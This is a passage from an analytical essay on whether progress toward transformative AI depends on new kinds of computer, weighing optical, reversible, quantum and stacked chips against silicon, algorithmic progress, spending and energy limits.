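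| Site | Question | Forecast | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?" | 13% | October 2024 | 95 |
| Metaculus | The same | 7% | November 2025 | 97 |
| Metaculus | "Quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040?" | 62% | October 2024 | Not shown |
| Metaculus | "How many qubits will the best quantum processor have by the year 2050?" | 2.69 million | November 2025 | 6 |
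| Manifold | "Will there be a mass-produced reversible computer on the market by 2032?" | 25% | 2024 | 15 |
| Manifold | "Will the first optical computer be sold on the consumer market before 2025?" | 11% | 2024 | Not shown |
| Manifold | "Will most computers still run on silicon-based hardware in 2100?" | 49% | 2024 | Not shown |

Of the questions for which a number is available, the one about photonic tensor cores has by far the most participants, but they disagreed widely. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a median of 13 per cent and a range of 5 to 21 per cent. The median's fall to 7 per cent a year later partly reflects the approaching deadline. If forecasters had spread the 13 per cent evenly over the time left, a year without success would have lowered it to about 10. "Ubiquitous" is also a far stricter condition than 3,000 sales or a 1 per cent share, so someone could expect optical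 processors to sell well and still answer 7 per cent.

Manifold's question about reversible computers, by contrast, sets a lower bar than the mass production mentioned in its title. The answer is yes if consumers can buy one such system by the end of 2031. The maker has to market it as reversible or adiabatic, independent experts must not dispute the label, and its main circuits have to save energy. A single development kit might qualify. The optical question also depends heavily on the word "consumer". Q.ANT's first commercial processor met the deadline, but it was a server for specialists.

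In a market with 15 participants, one trader can move the price a long way. Manifold's *In which year will a quantum computer with at least 1,000 logical qubits …* appears to have only six traders, and it gives a 58 per cent chance of a demonstration by the end of 2030. IBM's roadmap calls for 200 logical qubits in 2029 and 2,000 in 2033. The six people who answered the Metaculus question about qubits were more cautious, with a range for 2050 of 140,000 to 18.5 million physical qubits. The machine that Hoefler and colleagues analysed would need about 19 million.

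Individual opinions vary even more. In an online discussion of hardware trends, one commenter ranked the readiness of reversible computing between that of von Neumann probes (spacecraft that copy themselves) and warp drive. Another first gave a probability of 1 to 5 per cent that a company worth at least $100 million would create reversible computers by 2100, and later put the chance of reversible computing by that date at between 50 and 90 per cent. The increase followed an exchange about whether quantum computers count as reversible, so it was at least partly due to the definition and not to news about hardware. *Optical Computing*, an issue of the newsletter State of the Future, is optimistic about optics and predicts that "optoelectronic processing chips" will have 30 per cent of the high-performance computing market by 2030. This forecast is bold if the phrase means only optical processors,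 but much less so if it includes electronic chips with optical links.

None of these forecasts is about FLOP per dollar. The 2022 tournament did ask forecasters about it, but not separately for each kind of machine. Together, the forecasts support only the weak conclusion that people who follow the subject don't expect optical processors to take over machine learning this decade.

### Earlier rivals of the silicon transistor

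Earlier attempts are at least as informative as these forecasts. From the 1960s, IBM developed a computer based on Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that change state within a few trillionths of a second. The company ended the programme in 1983 because its fast memory chips were behind schedule and silicon had improved so much that the finished machine would have had too small a lead over it.

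Electrons move several times faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon, and Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, used gallium arsenide for his Cray-3. His company delivered one machine to a user in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995. The market for the material turned out to be lasers and the radio amplifiers in mobile phones.

Bubble memory stored bits as tiny magnetised regions moving through a thin film. It kept its contents without power and had no moving parts. In the late 1970s several large manufacturers expected it to replace disks, but most gave up in the early 1980s as disks and memory chips became cheaper. Bell Labs spent much of the 1980s on optical logic and showed a simple digital optical processor in 1990, but it never became a product.

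Optane, a type of memory that Intel and its partner Micron announced in 2015, came closest to success. It was faster than flash and cheaper than a computer's main memory. It worked and was on sale for five years, but the factories never reached the volume that would have made it cheap, and programs needed changes to benefit fully from it. Intel abandoned it in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

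Three other new technologies succeeded. Millions of video game players had bought graphics processors before researchers trained neural networks on them. Samsung began mass production of stacked flash memory in 2013, and within a few years it had replaced flat flash memory. High-bandwidth memory also appeared in 2013, was used in an AMD graphics card in 2015 and soon became standard in AI GPUs.

All five failures depended on a new kind of switch or memory cell, while the three successes rearranged silicon circuits that factories could already make. Each success also improved one part of a computer without changing the rest. By this pattern, stacked chips have good prospects, and adiabatic CMOS at least doesn't need a new device. Optical processors and quantum computers are more like the failures.

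It is tempting to turn this into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after s successes in n attempts as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in five attempts, the rule gives a new device a 1/7, or 14 per cent, chance of success. But those five are famous because they failed. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, memory chips replaced magnetic cores, and CMOS replaced bipolar transistors, the faster but hotter type that mainframes used until the 1990s. Including these makes three successes in eight attempts, which raises the estimate to 40 per cent. A different list would give a different figure, and neither estimate is for success by a particular date.

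The switch from bipolar transistors to CMOS is probably the best precedent for Cotra's argument. Bipolar transistors had reached a limit on heat, much as conventional silicon may reach a plateau. CMOS was slower at first, but manufacturers had already made it in volume for watches and calculators, so it was ready when mainframe designers needed it. Of the four candidates, only stacked chips have a comparable market in which to develop.

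### What a logic device has to do

In *What makes a good computer device?* (1985), the IBM physicist Robert Keyes asked why so many fast switches had failed to displace the transistor. He answered that a computer contains huge numbers of devices, no two of them exactly alike, and that they work in heat and electrical noise. A switch that performs well alone in a laboratory may be useless in a computer if the others have to match it precisely.

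David Miller, who invented the switches in Bell Labs' optical processor, turned similar concerns into a list in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?* (2010):

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cascading | One device's output has the right form to be the next device's input |
| Fan-out | One output is strong enough to drive at least two inputs |
| Restoration | Each stage turns a degraded signal back into a clean 0 or 1 |
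| Isolation | Signals reflected from the output don't act on the input |
| No critical biasing | The device works without very precise adjustment |
| Independence from loss | Losing part of a signal on the way doesn't change a 1 into a 0 |

A CMOS gate meets all six tests. It connects its output either to the supply or to ground, so even a poor input produces a full-strength output. Optical switches usually fail several. Many produce light of a different wavelength from their input, or work only if a resonator is tuned almost perfectly. A bright beam that loses half its light may also be indistinguishable from a dim one.

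The criteria apply to digital logic. Present optical processors avoid most of them by leaving the logic to transistors, but must repeatedly convert signals between light and electricity. Stacked chips already meet the criteria because they use ordinary transistors. The criteria don't include price, though, and bubble memory and Optane failed on price despite working well.

### The moving target

A new machine has to beat the GPUs on sale when it launches, not those on sale when its designers began. If GPUs gain a fraction g in FLOP per dollar each year and the new machine doesn't improve, a lead of L disappears after

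t = ln L / ln(1 + g)

If performance per dollar improves by 35 per cent a year, a tenfold lead lasts ln 10 / ln 1.35, or 7.7 years. The actual rate depends on the period. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is 32 per cent a year, also the rate Cotra assumed. Since 2023, Epoch AI finds, it has improved by 49 per cent a year.

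| Initial lead | GPUs gain 32% a year | 35% a year | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.0 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 10-fold | 8.3 years | 7.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 100-fold | 16.6 years | 15.3 years | 11.5 years |

A slow launch can use up most of this time. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer even for companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and a new device also needs a production process, software and trials with customers. If all of this takes five years and GPUs improve by 35 per cent a year, they will be 4.5 times better by the launch, and a machine that was ten times better than GPUs in the laboratory will be 2.2 times better when it goes on sale.

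The machine then has to earn back its development costs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that developers stop training frontier models on a chip about 3.9 years after its release. GPUs improve another 3.2-fold in that time, so the machine would fall behind well before the 3.9 years were over. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging technologies, says in *Optical Computing* that optical processors are close to a commercial breakthrough but that catching up with decades of progress in silicon is an enormous task.

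The argument assumes that the new technology does not improve. If its FLOP per dollar rose by 60 per cent a year while that of GPUs rose by 35 per cent, its lead would grow by almost a fifth each year. Young technologies sometimes improve that fast because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. Optical processors could gain a great deal just from larger matrices and newer electronics.

The argument also no longer applies once silicon stops improving. After that, a threefold lead would last until someone invented something better, and investors could accept a slow launch. A new device therefore has a better chance after the plateau than it does now, and the plateau is also when Cotra's model begins to depend on one. Development until then is hard to finance, because it means many years of work on a device that can't yet compete.

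### Software and factories

Programmers have spent almost twenty years writing software for NVIDIA's GPUs. A company that buys a new kind of machine has to adapt some of that software, and the cost is the same whether it buys one machine or thousands. If a company spends $100 million adapting its programs and the machine saves 10 per cent of its computing costs, it has to do $1 billion worth of computing to break even. Small customers don't do enough computing to recover the cost of adapting their programs, however good the machine is.

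Limited manufacturing capacity is another obstacle. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the supply of logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. A machine with a new kind of arithmetic unit would still need memory, and its maker would have to compete for it with NVIDIA and Google. Limited capacity would be an especially serious problem for reversible chips if they needed several times as much silicon for the same work. Q.ANT can make its optical chips in older factories, although its pilot line is still small.

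### Why a launch might be easier now

A maker of AI hardware today needs only a few customers, whereas earlier challengers to silicon had to win over many who were fairly content with it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Leading AI companies for which figures exist spend more than half their money on chips and computing time, so even a modest saving is worth a lot to them. Such a company can easily afford $100 million to adapt its software.

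Google's TPU shows that one large buyer can be enough to sustain a new chip. Google used it in its own data centres for years and wrote the software itself. It now holds more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, as Epoch AI reports. OpenAI now has its own chip too, which Broadcom has started shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Buyers also commit years ahead. Anthropic has ordered about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. At Rubin's 2.5 kilowatts per chip, this order would be 1.4 million chips, more than 450 times the threshold of 3,000.

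The chip shortage further reduces how good a new machine must be to sell. A company that can't get enough GPUs might buy a machine that only matches them, provided it comes from a separate supply chain. Such a machine wouldn't need a tenfold lead, and the continuing improvement of GPUs would matter less.

All of these new chips, however, use ordinary CMOS transistors, and most come from the same manufacturer, TSMC. Buyers' willingness to accept these unfamiliar designs therefore doesn't show that they will accept an unfamiliar device. Long contracts also commit money and electricity that might otherwise have gone to a newcomer. And because there are so few large buyers, a machine that disappoints two or three of them in trials may have nobody left to buy it in quantity.

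## Does AI progress depend on new kinds of computer?

Sempere and his co-authors asked about the four kinds of computer because they took Cotra's model to rely on them. Their reasoning amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Transformative AI needs far more compute than anyone could buy in the 2020s.
2. Conventional silicon, larger budgets and better algorithms will not supply it.
3. Some other kind of computer will beat silicon in FLOP per dollar on the work AI needs.
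4. Factories will produce that computer in volume before something else meets the need.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that AI progress depends on new kinds of computer, and premises 3 and 4 imply that these computers will be available in time. Someone who accepts the first conclusion but doubts the second should expect transformative AI to arrive very late, or never.

### How much compute transformative AI needs

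The best support for a large compute requirement is the gap between Cotra's estimates and the capacity of today's largest machines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked on one training run for nine months at half its peak speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Algorithms have improved since 2020, perhaps threefold a year, so matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The middle of Cotra's distribution is roughly 10^35 FLOP, about 4,000 times more.

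Current models also fall short of skilled workers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. We can't tell from this test how much more compute would close the gap.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI progress, thinks Cotra's distribution puts far too much weight on huge requirements. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that all computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that really used 10^23 FLOP could then have used 10^35. He describes five things that researchers might have built by the end of 2020:

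| Project | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a game-playing network the size of a human brain on 30,000 video games, then on text and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10^17 weights, and have copies of it divide tasks into steps and check each other's work |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve simulated creatures in a world designed to reward intelligence, with a millionth of the compute in Cotra's evolution anchor |
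| Skunkworks | Let a program invent and improve engineering designs by testing them in very detailed simulations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a brain from an imperfect scan, run it for a year, and repeat with ten billion variations |

Kokotajlo puts the chance that at least one such project would have produced transformative AI at 90 per cent, or 99 per cent if he ignores other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates that even 80 per cent would move the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2040. With the distribution he finds reasonable and Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the median is about 2030.

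This argument relies on imagination, since nobody can run the experiment. The projects also need things that faster computers don't provide, such as 10^17 useful pieces of training data or a good scan of a brain. The five projects' chances of success aren't independent either, because they would probably all fail if scale can't replace some missing insight.

But the thought experiment corrects a bias in the anchors. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that asking how much compute a technology needs assumes that the technology is a sensible use of that compute. Fixing the amount first encourages people to look for ways to get the same result with less, and each one they find lowers the requirement. Epoch AI has also built a forecasting model that bounds the requirement without using biology. It relies on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's training compute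 and its performance.

Recent progress gives some support to a lower compute requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites measurements by METR, a group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. By then, the best systems could do software tasks that take a person many hours. The review compares these task lengths directly with Cotra's effective horizon, but the effective horizon is instead the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. Developers did much of these systems' training by having them predict the next word, where feedback is immediate. The systems' ability to handle tasks lasting hours suggests that training for long tasks doesn't require equally slow feedback, which counts against the anchors that require more compute.

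### The forecasts after six years

The same review compares Cotra's forecasts with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox on a later model. Crox took his growth rates from Epoch AI. Cotra's forecasts were close for spending and FLOP per dollar. But effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew about 10.7-fold a year, while the review says she expected 3.6-fold.

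The figure of 3.6 calls for some caution, because the review also gives it as the measured growth in physical compute alone. But it is close to what Cotra's inputs imply. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, so spending would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.32 for cheaper compute and 1.3 for better algorithms gives 3.8.

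The difference between growing 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year compounds to about 230-fold over five years. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale, because they improved threefold a year instead of by 30 per cent. The review attributes part of the rest to longer training runs, which it says Cotra ignored. That criticism is only partly fair, because her model uses the total cost of a run, and longer runs cost more.

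Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. According to the review, later research found that the rate of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and image classification was an easy one. Her evidence suggested that the compute requirement halved about every 16 months, and she then assumed an even slower rate. Threefold progress a year would halve it every seven and a half months. She wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

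The review says that a newer model, Tom Davidson's (published by Open Philanthropy in 2023), gives a date of 2030 once it uses the measured growth rates. But Crox made two changes to the model. The new growth rates alone moved its date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, because he judged that AI could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, so the dispute over required compute matters at least as much here as the error about algorithms.

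Estimates of algorithmic progress are also less reliable than counts of chips. They usually measure how little compute researchers need to match an old result, which may not show how much easier a new one has become. But Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, also suggests that better algorithms have contributed to progress. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These were trained on ordinary GPUs to work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

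### Where the growth in training compute came from

Physical compute has grown quickly too, but much of that growth comes from sources that will run out, which is the best reason to think that present methods won't be enough. Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, so compute per dollar has grown only about 1.4-fold a year. Since 2010, training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to spending.

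A more detailed breakdown by Epoch AI covers leading models since 2018:

| Source | Growth a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69-fold | Budgets, factories and electricity |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | Runs of more than about nine months don't pay |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | The limits of silicon and of short number formats |
| Better use of each chip | 1.1-fold, from few data | A chip can't exceed its peak speed |

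The contributions multiply, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the logarithms. Without the last row, which is based on only 22 models, more chips accounted for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer training runs for 33 per cent and faster chips for 27 per cent. The three rates multiply to 3.6 rather than the 4.2 that Epoch AI finds for training compute directly, partly because some models lack data on some factors.

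The length of training runs will probably be the first of these to stop growing. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach nine months in about 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029. Beyond nine months, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. Longer runs have increased training compute about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers bought chips even faster.

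Chip designers have also nearly run out of shorter number formats. Epoch AI found that chip speed on a fixed 16-bit format has grown by 36 per cent a year, and developers gained more by switching formats. It also found that special matrix circuits are on average 11 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast on 8-bit ones, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA claims a single chip became 1,000 times faster in ten years, and that number formats contributed up to 16-fold, or 40 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Better manufacturing processes contributed only 2.5-fold, or 13 per cent. Designers can't repeat the larger gain from number formats because 4-bit numbers are already in use.

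Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long either. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to $300 billion, about 1 per cent of American GDP, by early 2028. Cotra capped the cost of a single training run at that share of GDP. Anthropic's figure includes serving customers and running experiments, so a training run would reach the cap later, but probably not many years later if its cost kept growing 3.5-fold a year.

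### How far these sources could go together

Growth in physical compute will therefore slow, perhaps around 2030. Whether that makes new kinds of computer necessary depends on how much compute the existing sources supply before they run out.

A rough calculation combines the limits from Cotra's own model. A dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP in 2020, by her corrected figures, and she saw room for a 144-fold improvement within silicon by about 2040. A budget of $300 billion would then buy about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. Algorithms would have to supply the rest. The table gives the gain they would need, and the year in which they would reach it if they kept improving at the same rate from 2020. (For the long-horizon anchor it uses Cotra's own figure of about 10^38 FLOP, which is ten times the one in Epoch AI's list.)

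| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Gain needed from algorithms | Threefold a year | 30 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP, the middle of Cotra's distribution | 2,400-fold | 2027 | 2050 |
| 10^38 FLOP, the long-horizon anchor | 2.4 million-fold | 2033 | 2076 |
| 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor | 2.4 billion-fold | 2040 | 2102 |

These figures show how much the need for new computers depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At the rate Cotra assumed, a developer would have to wait until the middle of the century or later, and a better computer could shorten the wait considerably. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, they would provide their share of the improvement needed before silicon stopped improving. The figures are not forecasts of transformative AI, because silicon and budgets also need time to reach their limits.

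Algorithms may not keep improving at the recent rate. Cotra capped the gain from algorithms at a hundredfold for the short-horizon anchor, and at threefold a year it would have passed that level in 2024. The cap now looks too low, but there must be some limit, and nobody knows where it is. If algorithms stopped improving tomorrow, they would have contributed about 700-fold since 2020, and even the middle requirement would remain out of reach by a factor of three or four, though a larger budget could cover that. The shortfall for the long-horizon anchor would be more than 3,000-fold, and closing it would take something like a new kind of computer.

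Conventional systems are also improving in ways that FLOP doesn't measure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips. It covers running finished models, not training them, but a growing part of AI's usefulness comes from letting models work on a problem for longer.

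### Whether another machine would be cheaper

The case for a cheaper successor to today's chips rests on history and on physical limits that computers have not yet reached. Computing has changed its basic device several times. An optical processor of the size Anderson and colleagues propose would do as much arithmetic as more than 100 Rubin chips. If it cost as much to own and run as 50 of them, it would more than double FLOP per dollar.

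However, nobody has shown that it could be built at that price, and the other candidates would do little to lower the price. Stacking dies uses as many processed wafers as placing them side by side. Reversible chips need more silicon for the same speed. Quantum computers are not a cheap source of FLOP. Optical and reversible machines mainly save energy, which costs too little today for the savings to pay for much extra hardware. That could change later in the century if everything except electricity became much cheaper, so the premise is more plausible for 2070 than for 2035.

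### From the laboratory to the factory

New devices usually take decades to reach mass production, even when they fit into the existing silicon industry. Hitachi researchers described a fin-shaped transistor in 1989, and Intel began mass-producing its own version in 2011. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, took even longer.

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Years |
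|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-shaped transistors | 1989 | 2011 | 22 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Bell Labs' digital optical processor | 1990 | None | 36 so far |
| Complete adiabatic circuits in CMOS | 1993 | None | 33 so far |

If a device that works in a laboratory in 2026 took as long as the two successes did, it would reach volume production between 2048 and 2059. Smaller changes also take years. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers changes that need no new material or device, only chips that support the format and training methods that work with it.

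A delay in launching a new kind of computer matters more while other sources of effective compute are growing quickly. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows a hundredfold in less than two years. A new machine with a hundredfold advantage would therefore bring any given level of effective compute forward by less than two years, and a delay of a few years in its launch would cancel the benefit. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, the machine would bring that level forward by about three years, or by seven if algorithmic progress also slowed to 30 per cent a year.

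Some candidates are already past the laboratory stage. Factories already stack cache under processors, and Q.ANT makes its optical chips with old equipment. AI companies could also pay for faster development than earlier buyers did. But the machines closest to volume production would probably bring the smallest gains, and a machine that offered a hundredfold gain would still need years of engineering before a factory could start making it. The idea that AI progress depends on new kinds of computer is most plausible if the need for more compute stays unmet for several decades, since even slow development would then finish in time.

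### If advanced AI is decades away

Many forecasters expect a long wait for artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when it would exist, defining it as AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of this before 2100 at about 80 per cent. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

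The year 2050 is 24 years away, slightly longer than fin-shaped transistors took to develop. By then, conventional silicon may have levelled off and budgets may be growing only as fast as the economy. If only algorithms were still improving, at 30 per cent a year, a hundredfold gain in FLOP per dollar would equal almost 18 years of progress.

An expert might expect AGI as late as 2050 for reasons other than a lack of compute, such as AI systems' current inability to learn on the job or some occupations' dependence on unwritten knowledge. Cheaper compute would then help mainly by letting researchers run more experiments. The experts' other answers fit this reading. They expect that by 2030 AI will complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 per cent success, and superforecasters expect this by 2028. So the experts foresee rapid progress on existing hardware, followed by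 a long wait for the remaining abilities. The survey's dates alone can't show how far more compute would shorten that wait.

### If electricity, money or chips run short

A shortage of electricity would make efficient computers much more valuable. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency about 1.4-fold, so electricity use has been growing about 1.8-fold. At that rate it would increase a hundredfold in eight years, by about 2033.

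If the supply of electricity were fixed, total computing could grow only as fast as FLOP per joule. A machine a hundred times as efficient as a GPU would then allow a hundred times as much computing, whereas today it would lower costs by about an eighth. There would then be a strong case for optical and reversible processors, even if they cost more to buy.

Two things weaken that case. Conventional chips probably still have room for a 200-fold improvement in efficiency, enough for about 16 years of progress at the present rate. Electricity companies can also build more power stations. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Local shortages are more likely than a global one, and a company that can't get a grid connection in one place can often build somewhere else. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale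 data centre takes about two years to build, far less time than it takes to develop a new kind of processor.

If a developer's budget stopped growing, it could get more physical compute for training only if compute became cheaper or it spent a larger share of the budget on training. Chips' FLOP per dollar has recently improved by 49 per cent a year, much less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. A machine with better FLOP per dollar would therefore be very valuable, but one that only saved energy would not help much. Investors who had stopped raising AI budgets might also be unwilling to pay for decades of hardware development.

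New kinds of computer might matter sooner as an alternative source of computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that almost all of it comes from one chip foundry in Taiwan. If a war or an earthquake stopped that foundry, a new kind of processor made in older factories elsewhere would be worth buying even if it were less efficient than a GPU. It would help much, though, only if its maker were already producing it in large numbers.

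### If AI speeds up chip research

AI might itself speed up the development of new hardware. Davidson's compute-centric model allows for this by simulating AI spending, software research and hardware research together. As AI systems automate more research tasks, software and hardware improve faster, which makes the next systems more capable. Cotra's model has no such feedback. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding it moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

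In the central scenario of Crox's update, algorithms become 1 million to 10 million times more efficient in the two years around full automation, and hardware about 10,000 times. Cotra could identify only a 144-fold gain within silicon, so the hardware gain would almost certainly require a new kind of computer. But AI would already be doing most of the research by then, so in this scenario advanced AI produces the new computers and doesn't need them to get started.

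Davidson and colleagues' later work for the research organisation Forethought estimates how far such feedback could go before it reached physical limits. It treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops:

| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 |
| Chip technology, within the current paradigm | About 2 |
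| Chip technology, approaching the Landauer limit | About 6 in total |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production, with all the sun's energy | About 9 more |

The estimate for chips uses the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least eight bits, and a few more for intermediate results. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips reach about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so their efficiency could improve by roughly six and a half orders of magnitude, and reversible computers could go further.

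This is probably too generous for ordinary logic. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. That would reduce the room for improvement to between four and five and a half orders of magnitude, even if each erasure took only one switch. The software figure is much less certain. It starts from the assumption that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, while the middle estimate for Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note.

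Even so, the estimates suggest that AI could progress a long way without new kinds of computer. An intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI ever faster) that relied on software alone could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. One that also included chip technology and production on Earth could increase it by about 24 orders of magnitude, of which about four would come from hardware beyond the current paradigm.

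The main objection to a rapid hardware explosion is that factories and experiments take time, however quickly AI thinks. Researchers have to make a device, test it, see how it ages and then learn to produce millions of copies with few defects. Davidson's model allows one year between a chip's initial design and its production, which is reasonable for a new layout in an existing process but very short for a new device. Forethought's researchers accept that better lithography machines would take longer than new chip designs, because using them often requires new factories.

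Physical work limits how much AI could speed up the development of a new device. Suppose a device takes 20 years to develop, with 12 spent on analysis and design and 8 on fabrication, testing and building a factory. If AI made the analysis and design ten times as fast, they would take 1.2 years and the whole project 9.2. Even with instant design, the project would take 8 years. AI could shorten those 8 years by running many experiments at once or choosing better ones, and robots might eventually build factories faster, but each of these gains needs equipment that somebody has to make first.

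AI researchers would probably improve conventional chips before replacing them, because new circuit layouts, better arrangements of memory and more efficient ways to stack dies can all use existing factories. The next few orders of magnitude of software improvement need no factory.
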